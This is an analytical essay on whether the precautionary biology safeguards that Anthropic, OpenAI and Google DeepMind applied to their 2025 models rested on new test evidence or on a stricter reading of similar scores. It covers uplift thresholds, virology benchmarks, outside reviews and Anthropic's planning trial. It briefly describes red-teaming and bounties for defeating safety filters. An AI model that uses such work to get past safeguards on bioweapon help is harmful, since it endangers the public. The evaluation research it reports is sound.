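# Did the 2025 precautionary biology verdicts on AI models rest on new evidence or on reinterpretation?

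## The three verdicts and the two explanations for them

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one before release for its ability to help people make biological weapons. They worry most about novices, because a model that answers questions, plans work and corrects mistakes might guide someone with ordinary scientific training through tasks that used to require a specialist. Since 2023 several developers have published policies that name a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter protection against theft of the model. Through 2023 and 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released their models without finding that any of them had reached that level in biology. Between May and August 2025 each company released a model with extra safeguards. All three called the step precautionary, and none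 claimed to have established that its model was dangerous.

### The three decisions

Anthropic issued the first of the three verdicts on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the safeguards its policy requires once a model may significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain mass-casualty weapons. In its *System Card* (2025), its report on testing the model, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and that it "cannot clearly rule out" the risk. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it, stayed at ASL-2, the level applied to every earlier Anthropic model.

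OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks for its user. The company treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its policy requires safeguards, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). Fortune (2025) quoted one OpenAI employee who thought a release without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

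Google DeepMind's decision came on 1 August, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google claimed less than the other two. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports only that the model had met the alert threshold, a warning line that Google sets below its capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google still had to study whether the model had reached the capability threshold itself, which it calls CBRN Uplift Level 1, and added safeguards because it could not rule this out.

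### Thresholds, tests and the burden of proof

All three policies depend on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. Researchers often give it as a ratio. If people with a model average 60 points on an exercise and people without one average 30, the uplift is 2. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance by the developer, at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. OpenAI's definition is in its *Preparedness Framework* (revised April 2025), and the other two developers restate theirs in the cards for Opus 4 and Deep Think.

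| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help must achieve | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significantly helps them to create or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons | Tools available in 2023 |
| OpenAI: High capability | Novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningfully assists them, enabling them to create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to tools available in 2021 |
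| Google DeepMind: CBRN Uplift Level 1 | An actor with few resources | Significantly assists with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and so substantially increases the ability to cause a mass-casualty event | Not using generative AI |

"Significantly", "meaningfully" and "substantially" have no numerical definition, so someone has to judge when a model has reached the threshold. As the last column shows, each developer measures against a fixed point in the past or against having no generative AI, so the gains of successive models add up. A model can therefore cross the threshold while improving only a little on a predecessor that the same developer judged to be below it.

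Nobody can test the threshold directly, because that would mean having novices try to make a weapon. Developers instead use substitutes such as virology exams, laboratory planning exercises, and "red-teaming", in which experts probe a model for dangerous help. Anthropic sorts its tests into two kinds. A rule-out test is meant to show that a model falls below a threshold, which a low score does, though a high score proves little. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It sets a higher bar and takes more resources to run, because it typically involves a trial with human participants. In one of Anthropic's test suites, a score under 50% rules the threshold out, a score over 80% rules it in, and anything between calls for more evaluation.

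Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, which can give evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability but can't prove that it has one. This limitation is common across the field. Google DeepMind says its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which appeared after the Opus 4 release, judged that poor scores are a good sign and that strong ones are highly ambiguous. When a model scores above a rule-out threshold, its developer therefore has one less reason to think the model is safe, but no proof that it is dangerous. As models improve, a developer that relies on such tests will eventually be able to report only that it cannot rule the danger out.

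The effect of a failed rule-out test depends on the burden of proof. The failed test triggers safeguards if the developer must show that a model is safe before leaving them off, but not if it must show that the model is dangerous before applying them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* put the burden on showing safety, because the company could release a model without the ASL-3 safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In explaining the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic wrote that the higher level also applies when it has not yet determined that a model is far enough below the thresholds.

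Anthropic did not write this rule for Opus 4. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) lists two revisions from the spring of 2025 and describes both as minor. The March revision dealt mainly with thresholds above ASL-3, and the May revision with which insiders the security standard has to guard against. If Anthropic changed its burden of proof that spring, it did so by reading "sufficiently" more strictly, which would not show up in the policy's text.

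OpenAI's rule was looser. Its framework combines "indicative thresholds" (scores fixed in advance on automated tests) with "holistic judgment" by an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group. The panel can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. Treating a model as High without definitive evidence doesn't exactly match any of these options, but OpenAI presents them as examples. The framework also commits the company to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

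### Two explanations

The companies had based their earlier conclusions on what their models could not do. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards, could not pose severe biological risk. Google DeepMind reported that outside testers had regularly found its models able to summarise knowledge and sketch strategies, but unable to provide the consistent, verified detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need. Anthropic had kept every model at ASL-2. All three companies then changed their conclusions within eleven weeks, and there are two main explanations for the change.

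On the new-evidence account, testers found abilities in the 2025 models that earlier models had lacked, and the developers responded as their policies required. Several of Anthropic's outside red-teamers reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently from any model they had previously tested". SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that examined ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, found it roughly level with its predecessor o3 on many tasks, but noted that its skill at finding and combining many sources gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" useful to a malicious person. Google ran its full set of evaluations on Deep Think because of what it called "exceptional differences" from earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro models. Defenders of this account can add that expert judgement is evidence even when no score crosses a threshold, particularly when the scored tests no longer distinguish one model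 from the next.

On the reinterpretation account, scores rose in 2025 much as they had before, but developers began to ask whether they could still show a model was safe, rather than whether it was dangerous. They also had non-scientific reasons for caution, including their reputations and the regulation they expected. The same documents support this reading too. OpenAI attributed its decision to "an incremental improvement" on models that were "already on the cusp", and argued that steps that look minor individually can together carry a model over the threshold. Google DeepMind wrote that Deep Think "continues the trend". Anthropic said that it had foreseen the move when it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that acting early let it develop and refine the protections before it needed them. The benefit of acting early would have applied at almost any test score. In *Risky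 Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praised OpenAI's caution in classifying the agent as High "even without definitive evidence of risk".

Calling a verdict a reinterpretation doesn't imply that it was wrong or insincere. Epoch AI's analysts thought that the existing tests gave no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they still found Anthropic "largely justified" because the tests left the danger plausible. The disagreement is over what changed in 2025, not whether the developers were right to act. Someone could approve of all three decisions and still think that the models had barely changed.

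### An invented test and an invented decision

To illustrate the difference, suppose a developer gives every new model one test and clears any that scores below 50. The developer cleared last year's model, which scored 45, but this year's model gets a precautionary verdict. Any of four changes could have produced that verdict. The final column shows how last year's model would fare under this year's method.

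| What changed | This year's model | Last year's model, judged the new way |
|---|---|---|
| The score rose | Scores 55 against a line of 50 | Still cleared, at 45 |
| The developer lowered the line to 40 | Scores 45, as last year's did | No longer cleared |
| A new marking scheme regraded the same answers | Scores 55 for answers that used to earn 45 | No longer cleared, at 55 |
| The developer added a new kind of test | Scores 45 on the old test and fails the new one | Unknown until someone runs the new test on it |

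Only the higher score is clearly new evidence about the model. A lower threshold or a new marking scheme is a change in the developer's method, though the method may well have improved. An added test could be either, because it may reveal an ability that appeared this year or one that last year's model already had and nobody had measured. Re-evaluating the model that passed can show which. Anthropic did this for one of its trials when it published a score for Claude Sonnet 3.7 under a marking scheme that the graders had since updated.

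Under the rule about being "sufficiently far away", a developer that demands a comfortable margin may also decline to clear a model that has passed, such as one that scores 48 when the line is still 50 and the marking hasn't changed. This happened in Anthropic's trial of planning help from Opus 4, where the result was under the company's stated line but the company considered it too close.

A second invented example uses no scores. Suppose a developer values the harm from a catastrophic misuse of its model at 100 and the cost of safeguards at 5, in the same units, and the safeguards would prevent the harm entirely. Safeguards are worth their cost when the chance of that misuse without them exceeds 5%, because the expected harm is then more than 5. If three successive models bring that chance to 2%, 4% and 6%, the developer adds safeguards only to the third. The risk rose no more between the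 second and third models than between the first two, and testers need not have found anything of a new kind.

The verdict can also change while p stays the same. If p is 4% and the cost of safeguards falls from 5 to 3, perhaps because engineers have finished building the filters, the break-even point drops to 3%. The developer should then apply safeguards to a model that it would have released without them a year earlier. If the cost stays at 5 but the developer counts lawsuits and lost reputation as part of the harm, the total harm rises from 100 to 150. The break-even point is then 5 ÷ 150, or about 3.3%, so the developer should again apply safeguards to the 4% model. Weak safeguards raise the break-even point. If they prevent only half the harm, it doubles to 10% in the original case.

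Real developers don't know p this precisely. Anthropic wrote that it was not sure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. Google DeepMind surveyed experts on how much its model would raise an attacker's chance of success, and the experts gave varying estimates of the chance without the model. With inputs this uncertain, a developer could easily miss a move from 4% to 6%, or find one only because it had surveyed different experts.

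### What the record should contain if each is right

If the new-evidence account is correct, each model that received a precautionary verdict should have scored clearly higher than the last model its developer cleared, when both took the same test and were marked the same way. That gap should be larger than the gaps between earlier models. The model should also have crossed thresholds that the developer set before testing. Models from different companies with equal scores should have received the same verdict. Later and harder experiments, such as trials in which novices do real laboratory work, should find that these models help in ways that similar trials did not find with older models.

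If the verdicts rested on reinterpretation, we would expect the reverse on most of these points. Some models would have received precautionary verdicts while staying under the preset thresholds, earlier models would have crossed the same thresholds without receiving one, and models with equal scores would have received different verdicts. The timing would also follow the readiness of safeguards, or dates in the legal calendar, more closely than any jump in the results.

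Some items on these lists are stronger evidence than others. A crossed line means little on a saturated test, where scores are so high that they no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones. Equal scores with unequal verdicts may reflect only the burden of proof, since a company that must demonstrate danger and one that must demonstrate safety can read the same result correctly and still act differently. Advance warning is weaker evidence for reinterpretation than it first appears. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level. That forecast is consistent with steady gains, but such gains can be real and can eventually produce an ability that no earlier model had.

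Both explanations can be partly true, even of a single decision, and their shares can differ by company. Suppose an agent's skill at combining scattered sources really was new in July 2025 and raised a developer's estimate of the danger from 4% to 6%. That finding would be new evidence, but it would not have changed the verdict at a company whose break-even point was 10%.

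## The virology test and outside reviews of spring 2025

For the first half of 2025, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closest to a single test for comparing successive models under the same scoring. Jasper Götting and colleagues published it in April 2025, a month before Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4. By the end of June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each reported scores on some version of it.

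### How the test works

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built the test with 57 expert virologists. It has 322 multiple-choice questions, many with an image. A typical question describes a laboratory experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the test-makers' side, many questions came from niche practical problems the virologists had met in their own work, and the writers aimed for ones that a web search would not easily answer. SecureBio limited the topics to virology methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, and left out overtly hazardous material.

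Even questions that are hard to search for can leak. If they appeared online with their answers, a developer might accidentally train a model on them, and the model's score would then measure memory. To guard against this, SecureBio now keeps a separate set of questions that no outside body sees and checks whether models do worse on it. It also plants distinctive strings of text in its tests and looks for leaked copies.

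Each question can have several correct answers, and a test-taker scores only by choosing exactly the right set. If a question offers five statements and someone judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, they will get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). Someone who judges each statement correctly 85% of the time will get about 44%, so a lead of 11 percentage points on single statements doubles the score.

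The test-makers gave each expert questions from their own sub-field, excluding any they had helped write or review. In the TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Chow reported that the experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. AI Frontiers placed o3 at the 95th percentile of the experts. These scores don't mean that o3 knew twice as much virology as a virologist, since the experts' low average reflects the marking and the narrowness of the questions more than their competence.

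### A new ability or a steady rise

OpenAI's models have the clearest series of scores. The first three scores in the table come from *Biological weapons development*, a TakeoverBench web page that collects test results, and their percentiles come from AI Frontiers. The last row is SecureBio's own measurement of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5.

| Model | Date | VCT score | Rank among the experts |
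|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 19% | 53rd percentile |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | 89th percentile |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% | 95th percentile |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% | Above every expert tested |

The scores rose by about 2.4 points a month between GPT-4o and o1, and by about 2.1 between o1 and o3. The rate did not increase in the spring of 2025, and it fell to about 0.7 over the year after o3.

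Models had also reached the experts' level well before then. GPT-4o came out a year before the first precautionary verdict. It scored slightly below the experts' average but did better than 53% of them, probably because a few strong experts pulled the average above the median. Cai similarly said in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's research, that GPT-4o matched the median virologist in that person's own narrow field.

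Anthropic's scores rose less smoothly. Chow gives 26.9% for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.6% for the October version. TakeoverBench lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 31%, and Claude Opus 4.1, from August, at 43%. That last gain of 12 points is the largest in the series and spans the release of Opus 4, so it gives some support to the new-evidence account. Part of the gain may come from comparing a mid-sized model with a larger one. It also brought Anthropic only to about the level of o3, which OpenAI had released in April without classifying it as High.

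The marking also affects how much models appear to improve. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the biology and chemistry sections of three model reports from that spring. OpenAI had used an easier form of the virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer, and o1 and o3 both scored 59%. When SecureBio tested the same models under strict marking, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may have been saturated. Flat scores in a developer's report are therefore weak evidence that its models had not improved.

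The test-makers argued that their results were new mainly because of the type of knowledge involved. Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author, told TIME that models had been fairly strong on academic information for some time, but that it had been unclear whether they could offer detailed practical help, such as interpreting images or supplying the know-how that experienced colleagues pass on in person. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that earlier models had theoretical but not practical knowledge, and that newer ones were getting "a concerning amount" of practical knowledge.

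The VCT differed less from earlier tests than these remarks suggest. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons, suggested that these questions already covered some tacit knowledge, including the kind needed to troubleshoot experiments. On ProtocolQA, a test about common laboratory protocols, o3 scored 78% against an expert average of 79%. AI Frontiers called the VCT "another data point" and found its results unsurprising because models had been improving steadily across the sciences.

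The test-makers ran the VCT on models from 2024 as well as the latest ones, and the older models also did well. Developers learned something new in early 2025, but much of it concerned models they had already released. AI Frontiers acknowledged this and treated the late discovery as a reason to build safeguards at once. If VCT scores were proof of danger, they were grounds for safeguards on o1 and arguably on GPT-4o, so a developer that started to worry only with its 2025 models must have relied on other evidence or on a stricter reading of the same kind of score.

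### One test, three developers

The public saw the VCT results in April 2025, but Chow reported that the authors had sent them to the major AI companies "months ago". xAI acknowledged the paper in a risk framework it published in February. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Red Team* post that Claude had gone from below expert level on the test to comfortably above it within a year.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, was one channel for sharing such work. In *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the Forum reported that it had supported the VCT's development through its AI Safety Fund, and that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers could now obtain the questions. TakeoverBench quotes a later Anthropic system card that describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum".

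The Frontier Model Forum also drew up a common classification of biology safety tests with experts from its member firms. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts results into those suitable for the public, those for trusted experts only, and those to keep private. The Forum's AI-Bio Workstream aims for "common approaches to capability and risk thresholds". Companies that develop their threat models and thresholds together are likely to become worried at about the same time.

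They also bought or borrowed tests from the same few suppliers. The table draws on Reed and colleagues' comparison and covers the three reports they examined.

| Test-maker | OpenAI, o3 (April) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May) | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Early version of the VCT, one answer per question | VCT with strict marking, long virology tasks, a creative biology test | Early version of the VCT, one answer per question |
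| FutureHouse, a research non-profit | ProtocolQA, with open-ended answers | Four sets of laboratory questions | Three sets of laboratory questions |
| Gryphon Scientific, part of Deloitte since 2024 | Long biorisk questions, tacit-knowledge questions | Questions on bioweapons knowledge | None |

This overlap makes the near-simultaneous verdicts weaker evidence than independent tests would provide. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. If three companies each run an independent test, three flags are 64 times likelier if the models are dangerous than if they are safe (0.512 against 0.008). If all three run the same test and it errs in the same way each time, three flags are no stronger evidence than one, and the ratio is 4.

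The situation lies between these cases, because each company also ran its own tests. Epoch AI found that benchmarks, meaning automatically graded question sets, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and that the VCT was among the three most common. Google's verdict therefore relied most on the kind of test that companies share. The companies also used different versions of the VCT, so their published scores aren't directly comparable. Google gave no human baseline for its version. The published human baseline, 22.1%, came from the harder form, so comparing it with Gemini's score on the one-answer form makes the model look better relative to humans than it should.

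A common source explains why three companies became concerned in the same year, even if their models did not all cross a line in the same few weeks. It is less convincing as an explanation of the exact timing. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ordinary safeguards in February, and OpenAI released o3 in April below its High threshold, although both companies already had access to the test. OpenAI had the highest published score in April, but Anthropic issued its verdict first. OpenAI did tell TIME that it had put new biological safeguards on o3 and the smaller o4-mini, so some of its protection came before the formal classification.

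The time needed to build filters may explain part of the delay. AI Frontiers estimated that developing and installing them could take months, since a company has to define which questions a model should refuse, collect examples, and train and test the filters. Hendrycks told TIME that it would be "reckless" for companies not to have good safeguards within six months. All three verdicts came within those six months.

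The language developers used in their verdicts also had a precedent. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research that governments had commissioned from independent experts, described rapid gains on risk benchmarks and concluded that these made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". The warning was based on rising scores, but the question had already shifted from whether anyone had shown danger to whether anyone could still rule it out.

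### Two outside reviews that disagreed

On 12 June, between the Anthropic and OpenAI verdicts, Brent and McKelvey (2025) of RAND, an American policy institute, argued in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that existing assessments were too reassuring. They said assessors had wrongly assumed that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people can't easily put into words, and had relied on benchmarks that missed how models could help both non-experts and skilled people.

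Their argument against the tacit-knowledge barrier began with a case study of a Norwegian terrorist who taught himself difficult chemistry without formal scientific training. They then reviewed efforts to document laboratory work on viruses in writing, and used both sources to list "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that a model can describe in words. Finally, they talked with three models released in 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged that all three could accurately guide a user through a demanding laboratory process with potential for misuse. They reasoned that if a barrier consists of advice someone could write down, a model that can write it down lowers the barrier.

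Brent and McKelvey's argument is weakest in its definition of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a biosecurity blog post by a writer at the University of Virginia, explains that they treat knowledge as no longer tacit once someone expresses it. This definition makes it easy to show that models can supply whatever can be expressed, but leaves open how much of a novice's difficulty lies elsewhere, such as in recognising by eye that a step has failed. Brent and McKelvey's evidence came from conversations with models, which can show that the advice is accurate but not that a beginner could use it. They kept their conclusion in the final version, which RAND published in December 2025.

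Brent and McKelvey tested models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had released in 2024 without special biological safeguards. If their conclusion is right, the danger predated the models of 2025, and the precautionary verdicts were an overdue reinterpretation that corrected the mistake of clearing the earlier ones.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of published research. Several of them worked at Cohere, which develops language models. They asked whether researchers had a sound account of how AI could raise biological risk and reliable methods for testing it. They examined language models that help people find information and plan, and specialised AI tools for designing biological molecules. They called the existing studies early-stage, often speculative, and limited in method and transparency, and judged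 that neither kind of AI posed an immediate risk.

For language models, the review relied on four studies. In 2023, Soice and colleagues had three small groups of students without scientific training use chatbots to plan an attack. They reported worrying results but had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND added that comparison in 2024 with 45 participants, and OpenAI did so with 100, half of them biologists with PhDs. Neither found a statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without fully describing its method. Gryphon Scientific, whose questions OpenAI and Anthropic went on to use, had worked on three of the four studies.

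A study this small could miss a real effect, and the studies tested models from 2023 and early 2024. Peppin and colleagues first posted the review in December 2024, before the VCT appeared. In the final version of June 2025, they mentioned the test as one possible way to study laboratory troubleshooting and noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's deep research tool had raised questions about the companies' thresholds. Their main conclusions stayed the same. They described the danger as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and thought dismissing it would be irresponsible.

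Peppin and colleagues' more durable objection is that an attacker needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a working method of release as well as information. They knew of no study that connected better access to information with success at the later steps of an attack. Higher benchmark scores can't resolve that objection.

Both reviews found fault with the tests that developers used but drew opposite conclusions. Brent and McKelvey concluded that the reassuring results could not be trusted, while Peppin and colleagues saw the immaturity of the tests as a reason not to accept the alarming claims. They disagree partly about facts, above all how much hands-on skill matters, and partly about who bears the burden of proof while those facts are unsettled.

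### What question-and-answer tests can show

Defenders of such tests don't claim that a high score amounts to the ability to build a weapon. AI Frontiers called VCT performance "a reasonable proxy" for useful virological ability, because the questions resemble problems virologists face in the lab and the same skill serves good and bad purposes. In 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark* had addressed the objection that materials and equipment are the real obstacle. It argued that laboratory automation and outsourcing may erode that obstacle, that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it, and that more knowledge can add to the expected harm even if other obstacles remain.

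AI Frontiers went further, arguing that the chance of a deliberate release would grow by orders of magnitude if models spread the skills of a few hundred top virologists to hundreds of millions of users. This argument depends on a user with a model being roughly equivalent to a virologist, which Peppin and colleagues dispute.

The VCT's format gives some reason for doubt, because its questions include a competent description of the experiment and a list of possible answers. A novice would have to notice that something was wrong, describe it accurately and judge whether the reply made sense. Cai, speaking for the organisation that built the test, acknowledged that it measures only single-turn conversations and said that many biology tests were "pretty much saturated".

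Open-ended tasks are closer to real use but harder to grade. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a model write step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures and another program grade them. The instructions were relevant, but the researchers wanted a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy before drawing firm conclusions.

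Outsiders can check little of this. In the three model reports, Reed and colleagues found no example questions from the biology and chemistry benchmarks and no concrete statement of what result would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether the developer had decided beforehand to treat a given score as new evidence or as a routine gain. Trials with people instead measure what a novice achieves with the model's help. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, have funded one in which beginners attempt real laboratory work with a model or with the internet alone.

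## Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4, May 2025

### A decision taken before the results

Anthropic kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet at ASL-2 when it released the model in February 2025, judging it "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 threshold, although testers had found some uplift and better performance in every area they examined. The company also saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards.

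According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report released with Opus 4, Anthropic decided after the February launch to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's two reasons were to be ready and to start refining the protections early, and neither depends on anything Opus 4 could do.

Anthropic said in its announcement that it had "proactively decided" in the lead-up to the release, but it did not give a more precise date. It tests unfinished versions of a model throughout training, so early results from Opus 4 may have influenced the decision.

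By then the safeguards were well advanced. In October 2024 Anthropic had published a plan for them, based on filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers in real time. In February 2025 it could point to published research on such filters. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic offered outside security researchers rewards for defeating the new ASL-3 filters on Sonnet 3.7. This was the filters' first trial, and Sonnet 3.7 didn't require them.

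The testing programme is consistent with an early decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. In the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic wrote that its evaluations focused on ruling out ASL-4, the next level up, for both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and on ruling out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It did not list ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a focus. Testers ran much the same biology tests on both models, but a company that has already committed to the safeguards has little reason to spend weeks trying to show that a model doesn't need them.

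We can therefore learn little about Opus 4 from Anthropic's choice to apply ASL-3, because the company made it without waiting for a finding. But its statement that it could not rule the danger out is a claim about test results, so we can check it against the published numbers.

### "Sufficiently far below"

The rule behind that statement took effect on 15 October 2024, in version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic committed to testing whether its models fall "sufficiently far below" the thresholds. If it could not show this, it said, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when Opus 4 came out, keeps both passages unchanged, so the same written rule applied to Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.

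The October policy also requires Anthropic to show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold without a surprising advance in widely available ways of improving a finished model, such as better prompting. "Sufficiently far" thus includes a margin for later improvement, which the company explained in a footnote as headroom in case someone modifies the model or steals it in the months after testing. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes the clause on decisions, which requires staff to make "an affirmative case" that the threshold is far enough away.

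The policy does not specify how wide the margin has to be. Its first version, from September 2023, set a sixfold "scaling buffer". When Anthropic replaced that version, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. After October 2024 the size of the margin was openly a matter of judgement for the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer. They decide after one internal team has written up the tests and another has criticised the write-up.

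Anthropic gave two different grounds for the Opus 4 decision in its announcement. It first said that its policy "required" it to raise its safeguards when it had not yet determined that a model was far enough below a threshold. A few paragraphs later, it said that the policy "allows" it to err on the side of caution and use a higher standard than it is sure it needs. If the requirement applied, Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, so it had to raise its safeguards. If Anthropic was using the permission, the decision was voluntary and did not need any particular test result. The company never said which ground it relied on.

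Anthropic also said that it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. But read strictly, the policy allows a model to return to ASL-2 only if it is well short of the threshold.

### The planning trial

The most borderline result came from a trial with human participants, which few developers had run. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven AI companies, credited only Anthropic with such a trial, though Epoch AI mentions one that Meta ran on Llama 3.

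Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards, with a longer reasoning mode and an online research tool. The contractors Sepal AI and Mercor supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

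Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk at an acceptable level and that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The company conceded that written plans are a much weaker proxy than real attempts, which also depend on hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It adopted a similar threshold anyway, to be conservative.

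The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical mistake that would have made the plan fail. Opus 4's uplift was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3.

The control group scored 25%, so reaching the 2.8 threshold required an average of 70%. The Opus 4 group fell seven percentage points short. The next table shows how much higher each model's uplift would have had to be to reach 2.8.

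| Model and marking | Uplift | Increase needed to reach 2.8 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7, as marked in February | About 2.1 | 33% | ASL-2 |
| Sonnet 3.7, marked again under a newer rubric | 1.53 | 83% | ASL-2, already given |
| Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 65% | ASL-2 |
| Opus 4 | 2.53 | 11% | ASL-3 |

A single unwritten cut-off anywhere between 11% and 33% would produce all of these verdicts, so Opus 4 could have failed under the same standard that Anthropic applied to Sonnet 3.7. But nobody outside the company knows whether it had such a cut-off in mind. Anthropic could also have cleared Opus 4 at 2.53 and cited its published threshold with equal justification.

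The upper threshold, a fivefold uplift, may have been impossible to reach in this trial. The control group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. As Epoch AI pointed out in its June 2025 review, this makes sense only if a plan can score more than 100%, and the system card gives no range for the scores. If the maximum is 100%, the largest possible uplift was fourfold, and no model could have reached the level of significant additional risk by that measure. Anthropic offered an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, without defining the term. If raw uplift is the difference between the groups' scores, that threshold was also impossible to reach, because the control group's score left room for a difference of at most 75 points. If it is the score of the group with the model, Opus 4 fell 17 points short. The second reading matches what Anthropic registered in advance in February,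 that an average of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities.

In February, Anthropic had also set a lower threshold, treating an average under 50% as a sign that people had got several key steps wrong. Users of Sonnet 3.7 had already reached that threshold, averaging 50% in one trial and 57% in another. Anthropic did not repeat it in May.

### The new rubric

The February figure of about 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7 came from two trials. Participants had 12 hours over two days. Recruits from Sepal AI scored 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%. One employee scored 91%.

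Deloitte later updated its rubric, and in the May card Anthropic reported that Sonnet 3.7's uplift was 1.53 under the new version. It published neither the two averages behind that ratio nor what had changed in the rubric. Either the new rubric gave lower scores to plans written with the model, or it gave higher scores to plans from the control group.

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was 20% higher than the 2.1 Anthropic had published in February. When the same rubric is used for both figures, uplift rose 65%, from 1.53 to 2.53. This second comparison is fairer, and it supports the new-evidence account. In February, Anthropic had found that Sonnet 3.7 performed comparably to the previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Similar performance between those two models, followed by a 65% rise, is what one would expect if Opus 4 had a real advantage.

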